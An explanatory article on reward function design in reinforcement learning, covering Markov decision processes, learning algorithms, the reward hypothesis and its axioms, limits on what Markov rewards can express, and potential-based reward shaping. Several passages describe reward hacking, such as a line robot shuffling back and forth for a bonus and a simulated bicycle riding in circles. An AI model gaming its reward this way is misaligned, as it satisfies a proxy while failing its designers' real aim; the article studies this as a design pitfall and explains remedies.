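# Reward function design in reinforcement learning and the smoothness of engineered rewards

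## What is a reward function, and what does its designer decide?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes an action, its surroundings respond, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, controllers for walking robots and, in recent years, language models.

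A reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right action for each situation, as people supply the right answer for each example in supervised learning, so the reward function has to describe the whole task. The obvious choice, rewarding only a finished job, is often hard to learn from because a robot may never finish the job by accident. Designers therefore tend to use a smoother reward that rises gradually as the job nears completion. This is often easier to learn from, but it may describe a slightly different job.

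### States, policies and returns

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. Under the Markov assumption, what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for picking an action in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network.

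An agent that always took the largest immediate reward might do badly later on. The quantity to maximise is instead the return, a sum of all the rewards from step t onwards in which later ones count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

Outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over the runs its policy would produce. A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the return finite even if the task never ends. Many tasks end at a goal, a crash or a time limit, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that practitioners often discount in these tasks too.

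The theory relies mainly on two further functions. V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knows Q for the best policy can act optimally without planning ahead, by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

### A robot on a line

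For example, suppose a robot stands on a line with positions 0 to 10. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays, and moving left from 0 leaves it at 0. Reaching 10 ends the run with a reward of +10. Every other step earns nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

From position 0 the robot needs ten moves. The first nine earn zero and the tenth earns 10, discounted nine times, so the best achievable value is

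V(0) = 0.99⁹ × 10 ≈ 9.14.

From position 5 the value is 0.99⁴ × 10 ≈ 9.61, and from position 9 it is exactly 10. The values rise gradually towards the goal even though the reward is flat and then jumps. The differences between actions are small, though. At position 0, moving right is worth 9.14 and staying put is worth 9.04, because staying only delays reaching the goal by one step.

### How agents learn from reward

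The robot does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them, or do without them. Value learning keeps a running estimate of Q. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent shifts its estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max_b Q(s′, b)]

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the shift. This version of the rule is called Q-learning. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and α = 0.5. No estimate changes until the robot first steps from 9 to 10, when Q(9, right) rises to 5. In the next run, the step from 8 to 9 raises Q(8, right) to 0.5 × 0.99 × 5, or about 2.5. If the robot always steps right, the effect of the reward spreads back by one position per run, and the estimate for position 0 first changes in the tenth successful run. The agent also has to take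 some random actions, since otherwise it might never discover that a neglected action is better.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. After a batch of runs, they make the actions the agent took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed them. In the simplest version, a run that never reaches position 10 has a return of zero and so doesn't change the policy.

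Actor-critic methods combine the two ideas. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of the value function. If r + γV(s′) is higher than V(s), the step went better than the critic predicted, and the actor makes that action more likely. If it is lower, the actor makes the action less likely. Much robot training uses these methods.

All of them need the agent to encounter some difference in reward before they can improve anything. This is easy on the short line, where a robot that picks among its three moves at random takes 165 moves on average to get from 0 to 10. On a line that runs to 1,000, it would take about 1.5 million moves to reach the end.

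### The reward design problem

If the designer only wants the robot to be at position 10, the +10 reward captures that aim exactly. Usually, though, the reward differs from what the designer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the reward function that represents the designer's real preferences, which are complex and hard to write down, from the proxy that the agent optimises. Below, "true objective" means the designer's real aim, and "proxy reward" means a reward used in its place because it is easier to measure or learn from.

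Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of reward into a search problem. They start from a learning agent, a collection of environments, a set of candidate reward functions, and a fitness function F that expresses what the designer cares about. Each candidate reward leads to a different history of learning and behaviour, F scores that history, and the optimal reward is the candidate with the highest expected score. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, a system in which a language model writes reward code, use a more compact form: choose R to maximise

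F(A(R)),

where A is the learning procedure, which takes in a reward function and returns a trained policy, and F scores that policy. The two versions are not quite the same. Singh and colleagues' F counts everything the agent does over its lifetime, including its early blunders, while Ma and colleagues' F looks only at the policy that comes out of training. For a robot that can break things while it learns, that is a real difference.

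Sometimes the designer cannot set R equal to F, because F is a person's judgment or a test that only makes sense at the end. Even when the designer can compute F at every step, it may not be the best reward to train on. R matters in the formula only through A, which is a real algorithm with limited time and an imperfect way of exploring. A perfect learner would do best with the true objective, but an imperfect one may get closer to that objective by pursuing a different reward.

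Singh and colleagues built an example of this. Their agent lived in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another, and learned by Q-learning with γ = 0.99. Fitness, F, went up by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so it penalised thirst, which F ignores. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst also penalised it. If the penalty was too large, however, the agent spent so much time drinking that it ate too little. A reward that copied fitness, positive for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very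 poorly. This exhaustive search in one toy world establishes that a gap between the best reward function, R, and F can exist, but it gives little evidence of how large the gap tends to be in practice.

Even among reward functions with the same optimal policy, how well a reward works depends on the learner. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit, and kept the roughly 5,000 under which their target policy was optimal. With unlimited training, all 5,000 would produce the same behaviour, but over 10,000 steps of Q-learning they differed widely in how often the agent's preferred action was the right one. Ma and colleagues add that a single reward function may perform very differently when the algorithm's settings change.

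A reward should therefore be both faithful and learnable. It is faithful if a policy that scores highly on it also does well on the true objective, and learnable if a real algorithm can find such a policy in a reasonable time. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the extremes: added guidance that speeds up learning but biases the objective, and a task-completion flag in robotics that matches the aim well but is triggered too rarely to learn from.

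The line robot can show the conflict. To speed up learning, let the designer add +1 for every move to the right. Now the robot gets feedback from its first step. But walking straight to the goal has a return of about 18.7, while shuffling right and left forever has a return of about 50, and a good learner will shuffle. This is a small case of reward hacking, scoring highly on the reward in a way that fails the true objective. (One particular form of extra reward, potential-based shaping, avoids the trap.)

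### The decisions

The designer first chooses what to measure. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot that should push a heavy object to a target. If the reward mainly measures whether the object arrives, the robot may learn to throw it. The object's position is easy to read from a simulator, but careful handling is harder to express.

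The designer also chooses between a sparse reward, which is zero almost everywhere, and a dense one, which gives informative feedback at most steps. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density as the share of possible transitions that pay more than the usual amount, or base. On the line, that share is one transition in thirty, counting each action at each position. The base need not be zero. A reward of −1 per step with a bonus at the goal is still sparse in this sense, because a constant −1 doesn't indicate which direction to move.

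How hard a task is to learn with a sparse reward seems to depend more on how often the untrained agent succeeds than on the sparsity itself. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation, and compared a dense reward with a sparse one that gave −1 per step and +100 on success. The agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but reached the same performance by the end. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a reward for success alone raised a video model's score on mazes from 66.1 to 72.9 over 1,000 training steps, but on the puzzle FlowFree the score only went from 2.4 to 2.5. *T1* (2026), an agent that works through a computer's command line, had the same problem with an all-or-nothing reward, because attempts that satisfied part of a task earned zero. Its designers switched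 to counting the individual checks that an attempt passed.

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, distinguish sparse rewards that only a few actions can earn from those that arrive only after a long sequence of actions. In their model, an agent chooses a series of velocities and earns most of its reward for stopping close to a target. When the rewarded region is small, learning time grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions but hardly depends on the number of steps before the reward arrives. The model is deliberately simple (the agent cannot react to anything during a run), so the result may not carry over to tasks where a late reward makes it unclear which decision earned it.

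The scale and sign of rewards affect learning. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change the best policy, but it makes every policy-gradient update 100 times larger unless the algorithm compensates. Sowerby and colleagues compared a reward of +1 at the goal with −1 per step on a chain of 60 states, much like the line robot's, and found that the step penalty gave faster learning. When estimates start at zero, the penalty soon makes each action the agent tries look worse than the ones it has not tried, which leads it to explore. With a reward only at the goal, every action looks equally good until the agent reaches the end of the chain by chance.

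Whether a per-step reward should be positive or negative depends on how runs end. In a task where runs end in failure, such as balancing a pole on a cart, +1 per step is sensible because a longer run is better. On the line, runs end in success, so the same reward would give the agent a return of 100 for never reaching the goal and only 18.7 for walking to it.

The discount factor, γ, sets how far ahead rewards still count. At γ = 1, a slow run earns the line robot the same 10 as a fast one. A lower γ makes algorithms such as Q-learning converge faster, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose position 0 becomes a second exit, with a reward of +1, and the robot starts at 1. Walking right to the original exit is worth 9.23 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.58 at γ = 0.7, so the robot should go right in the first case and take the nearby +1 in the second.

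Finally, the designer chooses the weights. A reward is a single number, but most tasks involve several competing aims, so most reward code is a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues warn that overweighting any aim destabilises behaviour. Ma and colleagues print an example for a robot hand that turns an object to a goal orientation. It adds 0.5 times a rotation term to 0.3 times a term for keeping the fingers near the object, and subtracts 0.2 times a penalty on spinning speed. The weights look reasonable, but the penalty is probably the reverse of what a designer would want. As the code defines it, the penalty is zero up to a speed of 0.5, jumps to its full size just above that, and then shrinks as the object spins faster, so a very fast spin is barely penalised. No positive weight would fix this.

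## Can every goal be written as a reward function?

A designer can write a faithful reward only if one exists. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that one always does. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* quotes his claim, now known as the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time.

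Whether every goal can be written as a reward function depends on what it means to express a goal. If a goal is just one policy that always takes the same action in the same state, it is enough to use a reward that gives the agent 1 when it takes that policy's action and 0 otherwise. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex task. They therefore require the reward to rank all policies, including the mediocre ones, as the designer would. Many goals can't be expressed this way with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action.

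### What the designer's preferences must look like

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals qualify. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are records of what the agent observed and did, and over gambles between histories, since outcomes depend partly on chance. Four of their five conditions, or axioms, come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

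- Completeness: given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then swapping A for B in a larger gamble, with the odds and the other prize unchanged, makes that gamble worse.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability p at which "A with probability p, otherwise C" is exactly as good as B.

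Preferences that meet all four have a utility function u, which gives each history a number such that the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher average u. The designer could turn u into a reward by giving the agent, after each step, the amount by which that step changed the utility of the history so far. These rewards would add up to the right total, but each might depend on the whole history up to that point.

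The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes that dependence. Suppose the same step t comes before two different histories, A and B. The step may shrink the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it may not affect the comparison in any other way:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)]

If B is the empty history, with utility 0, and r(t) stands for the utility of step t alone, this becomes

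u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A).

That is the usual return, written one step at a time. For example, if A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, putting a step with reward −1 and γ = 0.9 before each makes them worth 8 and 2.6, so the gap falls from 6 to 5.4. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if such an r and γ exist. They have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

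The discount in this result can differ from step to step. A constant discount below 1 gives the ordinary discounted return, and a constant discount of 1 gives the plain sum of rewards. The designer's preferences determine the discount, so it is part of the goal.

### A goal with no reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines tasks by the behaviour a designer wants. The designer can name a set of acceptable policies, or give a full or partial ordering of either policies or trajectories (runs of a fixed length). A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same expected return from the start state and every other policy has a lower return. It expresses an ordering if the returns follow the designer's order. The paper proves that some tasks of each kind cannot be expressed by any Markov reward.

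Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions. In a version of it, a robot shuttles between rooms A and B and plays a high or a low tone on each visit. Alice wants the two rooms to get different tones and doesn't mind which gets the high one. So she accepts the policies high-low and low-high, and rejects high-high and low-low. Write a_H for the total discounted reward the robot earns in room A if it always plays high there, and define a_L, b_H and b_L in the same way. Then:

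return of high-low + return of low-high = (a_H + b_L) + (a_L + b_H)

return of high-high + return of low-low = (a_H + b_H) + (a_L + b_L)

The right-hand sides contain the same four terms, so the sums are equal whatever the rewards are. If every accepted policy scored higher than every rejected one, the upper sum would be larger, so no choice of rewards can make this happen. A reward function also can't express the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position.

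Alice could choose high-low and reward that, which would often be good enough. But if she gives a reward of 1 for a high tone in A and 1 for a low tone in B, low-high gets no reward and ranks last of the four policies, although she likes it as much as high-low. If the robot started near low-high, training would push it away from a good policy.

The example breaks the fifth axiom, which lets an earlier step shrink a preference but never reverse it. Alice prefers a low tone after a high one and a high tone after a low one. Abel and colleagues also give a counterexample in which Alice accepts just one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reject this counterexample because the two policies produce identical histories. Their objection seems fair, since a preference between the policies isn't about anything that happens.

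For a finite environment whose transition probabilities Alice knows, Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds a reward or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so it is linear in the unknown rewards.
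2. Do the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. These are the only rivals the algorithm has to check, because if a policy can be improved at all, changing its action in some single state improves it.
3. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to look for rewards that give all acceptable policies equal returns and beat the rivals by the largest possible margin.
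4. If the margin is positive, output the rewards. If it is zero, no reward expresses the task.

In the tone example, the competing options are high-high and low-low, and the largest possible margin is zero. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so checking a task is feasible in small environments.

Abel and colleagues used it to estimate how common such tasks are. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually in an environment with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share of such sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are probably not much like the tasks people set, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often designers run into the problem.

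### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate studied goals that engineers are more likely to have, which combine several aims, each with its own reward. They prove that if any Markov reward reproduces the designer's ranking of policies, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. Many goals can't be written as a weighted sum. Suppose a courier robot has three possible policies, scoring 10 for speed and 0 for care, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4. A designer who judges each policy by its weaker score prefers the third. With equal weights, the third policy scores 4 and the others score 5, and shifting weight toward either aim raises the score of the policy that specialises in it. Apart from degenerate cases, a weighted sum also can't express strict priority among aims, or maximising one aim subject to a minimum level of another.

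Risk aversion is also hard to express as a reward. Many people would take a certain return of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a concave utility function, under which each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can't apply such a function to the return. When γ is at least 0.5, any two rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories identically have returns that differ only by a shift and a positive rescaling. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned, which a Markov reward ignores. A suitable reward may still exist in a particular environment where many trajectories are impossible.

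They also introduce modal goals, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever going back. In a known building, the designer could list all the places with no way back and penalise entering them. But a door that locks behind the robot in one building may open from both sides in another, so the same reward would be wrong in one of them. Skalse and Abate prove that a modal goal has a matching reward in any given environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the goal never really depended on the environment. They consider this a serious limit because reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unknown surroundings. It matters less for robots trained in a simulator, where designers can check which moves are reversible, though making the list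 would still be laborious.

### Giving the agent a memory

A simple remedy for tasks like the tone example is to add the missing history to the state. If the state includes the last tone played, Alice can give a reward of 1 whenever the next tone differs. For "always move in the same direction", the state needs to include the direction of the first move. More generally, a monitor is a small machine that follows the agent's progress through a specification. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that when a monitor can track a history-dependent goal, adding the monitor's state to the agent's state allows an ordinary policy to be optimal for that goal. Reward machines supply this kind of memory in the form of a finite automaton, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains.

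Adding memory to the state also lets a reward function express one kind of risk aversion. If the designer values a total at its square root, the certain 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66 on average. When the state includes the total earned so far, the reward for each step can be the square root of the new total minus the square root of the old one.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) shows that, even with a running record of past rewards, an objective reduces to an ordinary reward only if it is an expected utility and meets a further condition on discounting. An objective that penalises variance is not an expected utility. Suppose the score is the average return minus five times its variance. A guaranteed return of 0 scores 0 and a guaranteed return of 1 scores 1, but a coin flip between them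 scores 0.5 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.75, which is worse than either. An expected utility would give the coin flip the average of the two guaranteed scores, which can't be lower than both. Ávila Pires and colleagues instead plan with the whole distribution of returns, which lets them optimise some objectives that aren't expected utilities.

Each addition to memory gives the agent more states to learn about. Memory also doesn't help with modal goals, which depend on how the environment works. Those goals require a reward function that takes the transition probabilities as an input, or an algorithm designed for them.

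### Using several rewards

Another option is to use several rewards instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that every set of deterministic policies has a vector of Markov rewards that characterises it. In the tone example, Alice could count high tones with one reward and low tones with another, and accept policies that earn enough of both.

Constrained problems are similar. The agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected return on others above a threshold. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a two-state example that no single reward can capture. In the left-hand state, the agent can stay, which earns 0 on both rewards, or move right, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. In the right-hand state, it can only stay, and gets +1 on both. Only the first step counts (γ = 0),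 the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, and the constrained reward must average at least 0. Always moving breaks the constraint, with an average of −0.6. Never moving satisfies it but averages only 0.2 on the main reward. The best policy moves with probability 0.25 and averages 0.4 on the main reward.

For any single reward, at least one deterministic policy is optimal, so no single reward can make this random policy the only optimal one. Adding the constrained reward to the main one with a suitable weight doesn't solve the problem. The right weight here is 1, which makes moving worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying. All policies then earn the same reward, including the one that always breaks the constraint. Szepesvári therefore describes a method that keeps adjusting the weight while the agent learns. Giving the agent memory would not help, because the constraint applies to an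 average over many runs, not to the history of any single run.

Constraints violate independence because a policy such as always moving can be unacceptable by itself but desirable as a quarter of a mixture. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) keeps independence and drops continuity. Under its "Safety First" axiom, a gamble with any chance of disaster, however small, is worse than every gamble without one. The reward then has two parts, and the agent compares policies first by their probability of staying safe and, only if these are equal, by their ordinary return. Unlike in constrained problems, there is always a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state.

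The drawback is that no other benefit can compensate for added risk. If one driving policy crashes on 0.10% of trips and another on 0.11%, the first ranks higher however slow it is. Few designers would want this for a delivery robot, and Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such strict priorities may be uncommon in practice. They add that a simpler single reward may be enough in a fixed, known environment.

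### Disputing the axioms

Some critics question whether goals have to satisfy the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped the field. In response, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues that living things violate two of the axioms. Completeness fails because there is no fact about which of two organisms in different niches is better. Independence fails because needs such as temperature and food have lethal limits, so they act more like constraints than like quantities to maximise. The argument about needs also applies to engineering, where safety limits often have the same form, but the argument about niches applies less well because a designer who has to deploy one of two policies must compare them somehow.

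Work from 2026 mostly adjusts the axioms. Many algorithms give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, which looks irrational under the independence axiom because a random choice between two plans should never be better than both. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) removes this conflict by applying independence only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own randomness. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) considers people who care about what would have happened had they chosen differently. Their preferences can violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if an outcome includes only what actually happened, but satisfy them if it also includes what might have happened. Like adding memory, this preserves the axioms by describing outcomes more fully. But an agent usually can't observe what might have happened, so a reward that depends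 on it would be hard to compute.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as one of many languages for describing preferences, each with its own strengths. Another is temporal logic, which is used to state conditions on the order of events. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a two-state environment, much like the robot's two rooms, where temporal logic can express an ordering of policies that Markov rewards can't. But when the policies and the environment are deterministic, temporal logic only sorts policies into two classes, so it can't put three of them in order. Abel and Ho note that Markov rewards also have a practical advantage, because existing algorithms can compute values from them efficiently, one step at a time.

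## Which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged?

An added reward can change the best policy even when it looks like plain encouragement, as the bonus of +1 per step right did for the robot on the line. With that bonus and γ = 0.99, walking straight from 0 to the goal is worth

(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹) + 0.99⁹ × 10 ≈ 9.56 + 9.14 = 18.70.

Stepping right and left forever earns the bonus on every other step:

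1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.25.

The robot can do slightly better still, at about 54.1, by walking to position 9 and then moving back and forth between 8 and 9, beside the goal but never entering it.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had the same problem with an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). In a soccer case from the same period, a program that earned a bonus for touching the ball learned to stay beside it and touch it repeatedly.

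### Charging for lost ground

In all three cases the agent could collect the bonus, undo its progress for free and collect the bonus again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules this out. The designer gives every state a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step from s to s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

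They proved that adding this reward does not change which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer picks.

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards along a run. For the first three steps, with the usual discounting, the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The discounted sum of the shaping rewards adds each intermediate state's potential on arrival and subtracts the same amount on departure, so these terms cancel. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the run never ends, and if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero as N grows. Shaping then changes the return by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

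Klassen adds that the same shift applies to every policy, including bad ones, so V(s) and Q(s, a) both fall by Φ(s). A policy whose return was within 0.1 of the best therefore stays within 0.1 of it. Potential-based shaping thus meets Skalse and Abate's stricter standard, which requires a reward to rank all policies correctly.

On the line, let Φ(s) = s for positions 0 to 9, and let Φ = 0 at position 10, where the run ends. The first step right now earns 0.99. The step back costs 1, which is worth 0.99 after one step of discounting, so shuffling has a return of exactly 0. Walking straight from 0 to the goal is worth 9.14, the same as before any shaping, because Φ(0) = 0. From position 5, walking to the goal is worth 4.61 instead of 9.61, and standing still forever is worth −5 instead of 0. The gap between the two is still 9.61, but the robot now gets some feedback at every step. (Whether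 it learns faster as a result is a separate matter.)

Leaving γ out of the formula can change the best behaviour. Suppose the designer chooses Φ(s) = 2s, still with zero at the goal, and uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Standing still then carries no penalty, and a robot that walks to position 9 and stays there has a return of about 17.3, against 9.99 for finishing. With γ included, the penalty for standing at 9 is 0.01 × 18 = 0.18 per step. Over an endless stay, the discounted penalties exactly cancel what the robot earned on the way there.

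### Why other forms carry no guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying all of it by a positive number, may make a worse policy score highest unless the designer assumes more about the environment.

In the undiscounted case, lecture slides from Brown University (2024) require the shaping rewards around any closed loop to add up to zero. If a loop's total is positive, looping becomes worthwhile in any environment where the agent can repeat the loop forever. If the total is negative, shaping may discourage the agent from a loop that the task itself rewards. When every loop adds up to zero, the total shaping reward between two states doesn't depend on the route. The designer can then pick a reference state and define the potential Φ(s) as the total shaping reward collected on the way from there to s, which makes every shaping reward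 a difference of two potentials.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same conclusion by counting visits. The discounted number of times the agent leaves a state must equal the number of times it starts there plus γ times the discounted number of times it arrives. With potential-based shaping, the terms subtracted for leaving and added for arriving cancel because of this balance alone. Any other form of shaping would need tuning to the transition probabilities of a particular environment.

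Such tuning is allowed, though. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against reading the converse as a rule that all useful shaping must be potential-based. The converse means only that other forms have no guarantee covering all transition probabilities. On the line, a bonus of 0.2 per step right would leave the best policy unchanged, and so would the original bonus of 1 if the robot couldn't move left. But the designer has to work this out case by case. If the goal reward were 9 instead of 10, the bonus of 0.2 would be enough to keep the robot shuffling.

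### Runs that end

The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) vanishes when a run goes on forever, but most training runs end, and the agent has some influence over where. Grześ gives an example with two exits, the first with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential zero, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent therefore prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

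An earlier proposal was to give no shaping reward on the last step of a run. Grześ explains that this only moves the problem back a step, because the potential of the state before the exit is then left over. Setting the potential to zero in whichever state the run ends solves the problem.

"Whatever state" includes one where a time limit cuts the run off, which is probably the easier case to miss. Suppose Φ(s) = 2s again, with the correct γ and zero potential at the goal, but every run stops after 20 steps. A robot that walks to 9 and waits there until the time limit has a return of 0.99²⁰ × 18 ≈ 14.7, which is more than the 9.14 for finishing. The run ends before the small penalties for standing still can add up. If the potential is also zero at the cut-off, the last step cancels the 18 and waiting is worth 0. Some algorithms instead treat a time limit as an interruption and add the critic's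 estimate of what would have followed. They should keep the ordinary potential, because a critic trained on shaped rewards already gives values that are lower by Φ(s).

When γ = 1, the leftover term doesn't shrink. In this case, the proof Klassen presents assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state with zero potential. Bahrpeyma notes that a designer who learns the potential from data has to set it to zero there by hand, because the learning process doesn't ensure it.

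The same condition matters when several agents learn together. Shaping should then preserve the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Potential-based shaping preserves them in general, but Grześ describes an exception in a two-player game with possible payoffs of 10, 9 and −10, where the first player can always steer towards the 9. No equilibrium of the original game leads to −10, but one does if the designer gives that outcome a large potential.

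### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, for example because the critic's estimates have improved. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, pointed out that the existing proofs assumed a fixed potential, and extended the result to shaping of the form

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s),

where Φₜ is the potential in force when the agent is at s and Φₜ₊₁ the one in force when it arrives at s′. The sum still collapses, because the credit for arriving somewhere and the charge for leaving it use the same number. Suppose the potential of position 5 doubles from 5 to 10 while the robot is on its way there. The robot gets 0.99 × 10 for arriving and pays 10 for leaving. If it got credit at the old value and paid at the new one, it would lose about 5 just for passing through, and might learn to avoid the place.

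Replay makes such a mismatch easy to produce. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later, when the potential may have changed. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. Recomputing the arrival term but not the departure term breaks the cancellation, so the theorem no longer applies. Recomputing both terms with the current potential gives a valid shaping reward at that moment, but the agent then works on a sequence of slightly different problems, all with the same best policy as the original. The theorem doesn't address whether a neural network can keep up with the changing values.

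### Advice about actions

A potential on states can mark position 9 as promising, but it can't directly express "turn left here". Researchers therefore extended potentials to state-action pairs, with shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The intermediate terms in the sum still cancel, but shaping now lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. If two actions are worth 5 and 4 and have potentials of 3 and 0, their shaped values are 2 and 4, so the worse action looks better. The agent has to add the potential back to choose correctly.

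Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake of this kind in a published method. The method, dynamic potential-based advice, takes any reward an expert gives, such as +1 for each recommended move, and learns an action potential whose differences reproduce it. Its designers argued that the agent only has to add back the initial potential, so no correction would be needed if that potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this holds only for the first state and action of a run, and that at every later step the agent has to add back the current potential.

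They tested this on a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of +1 at the goal and an expert who recommended moving away from it. Over 50 runs, the original method did not settle on the best route, even with more exploration, while the corrected method found it. But when the expert gave good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. They attribute this to the potential changing during learning. Good advice makes the potential more and more negative, so the amount the agent adds back is lower than the amount that shaped its earlier rewards, which counts against the recommended action.

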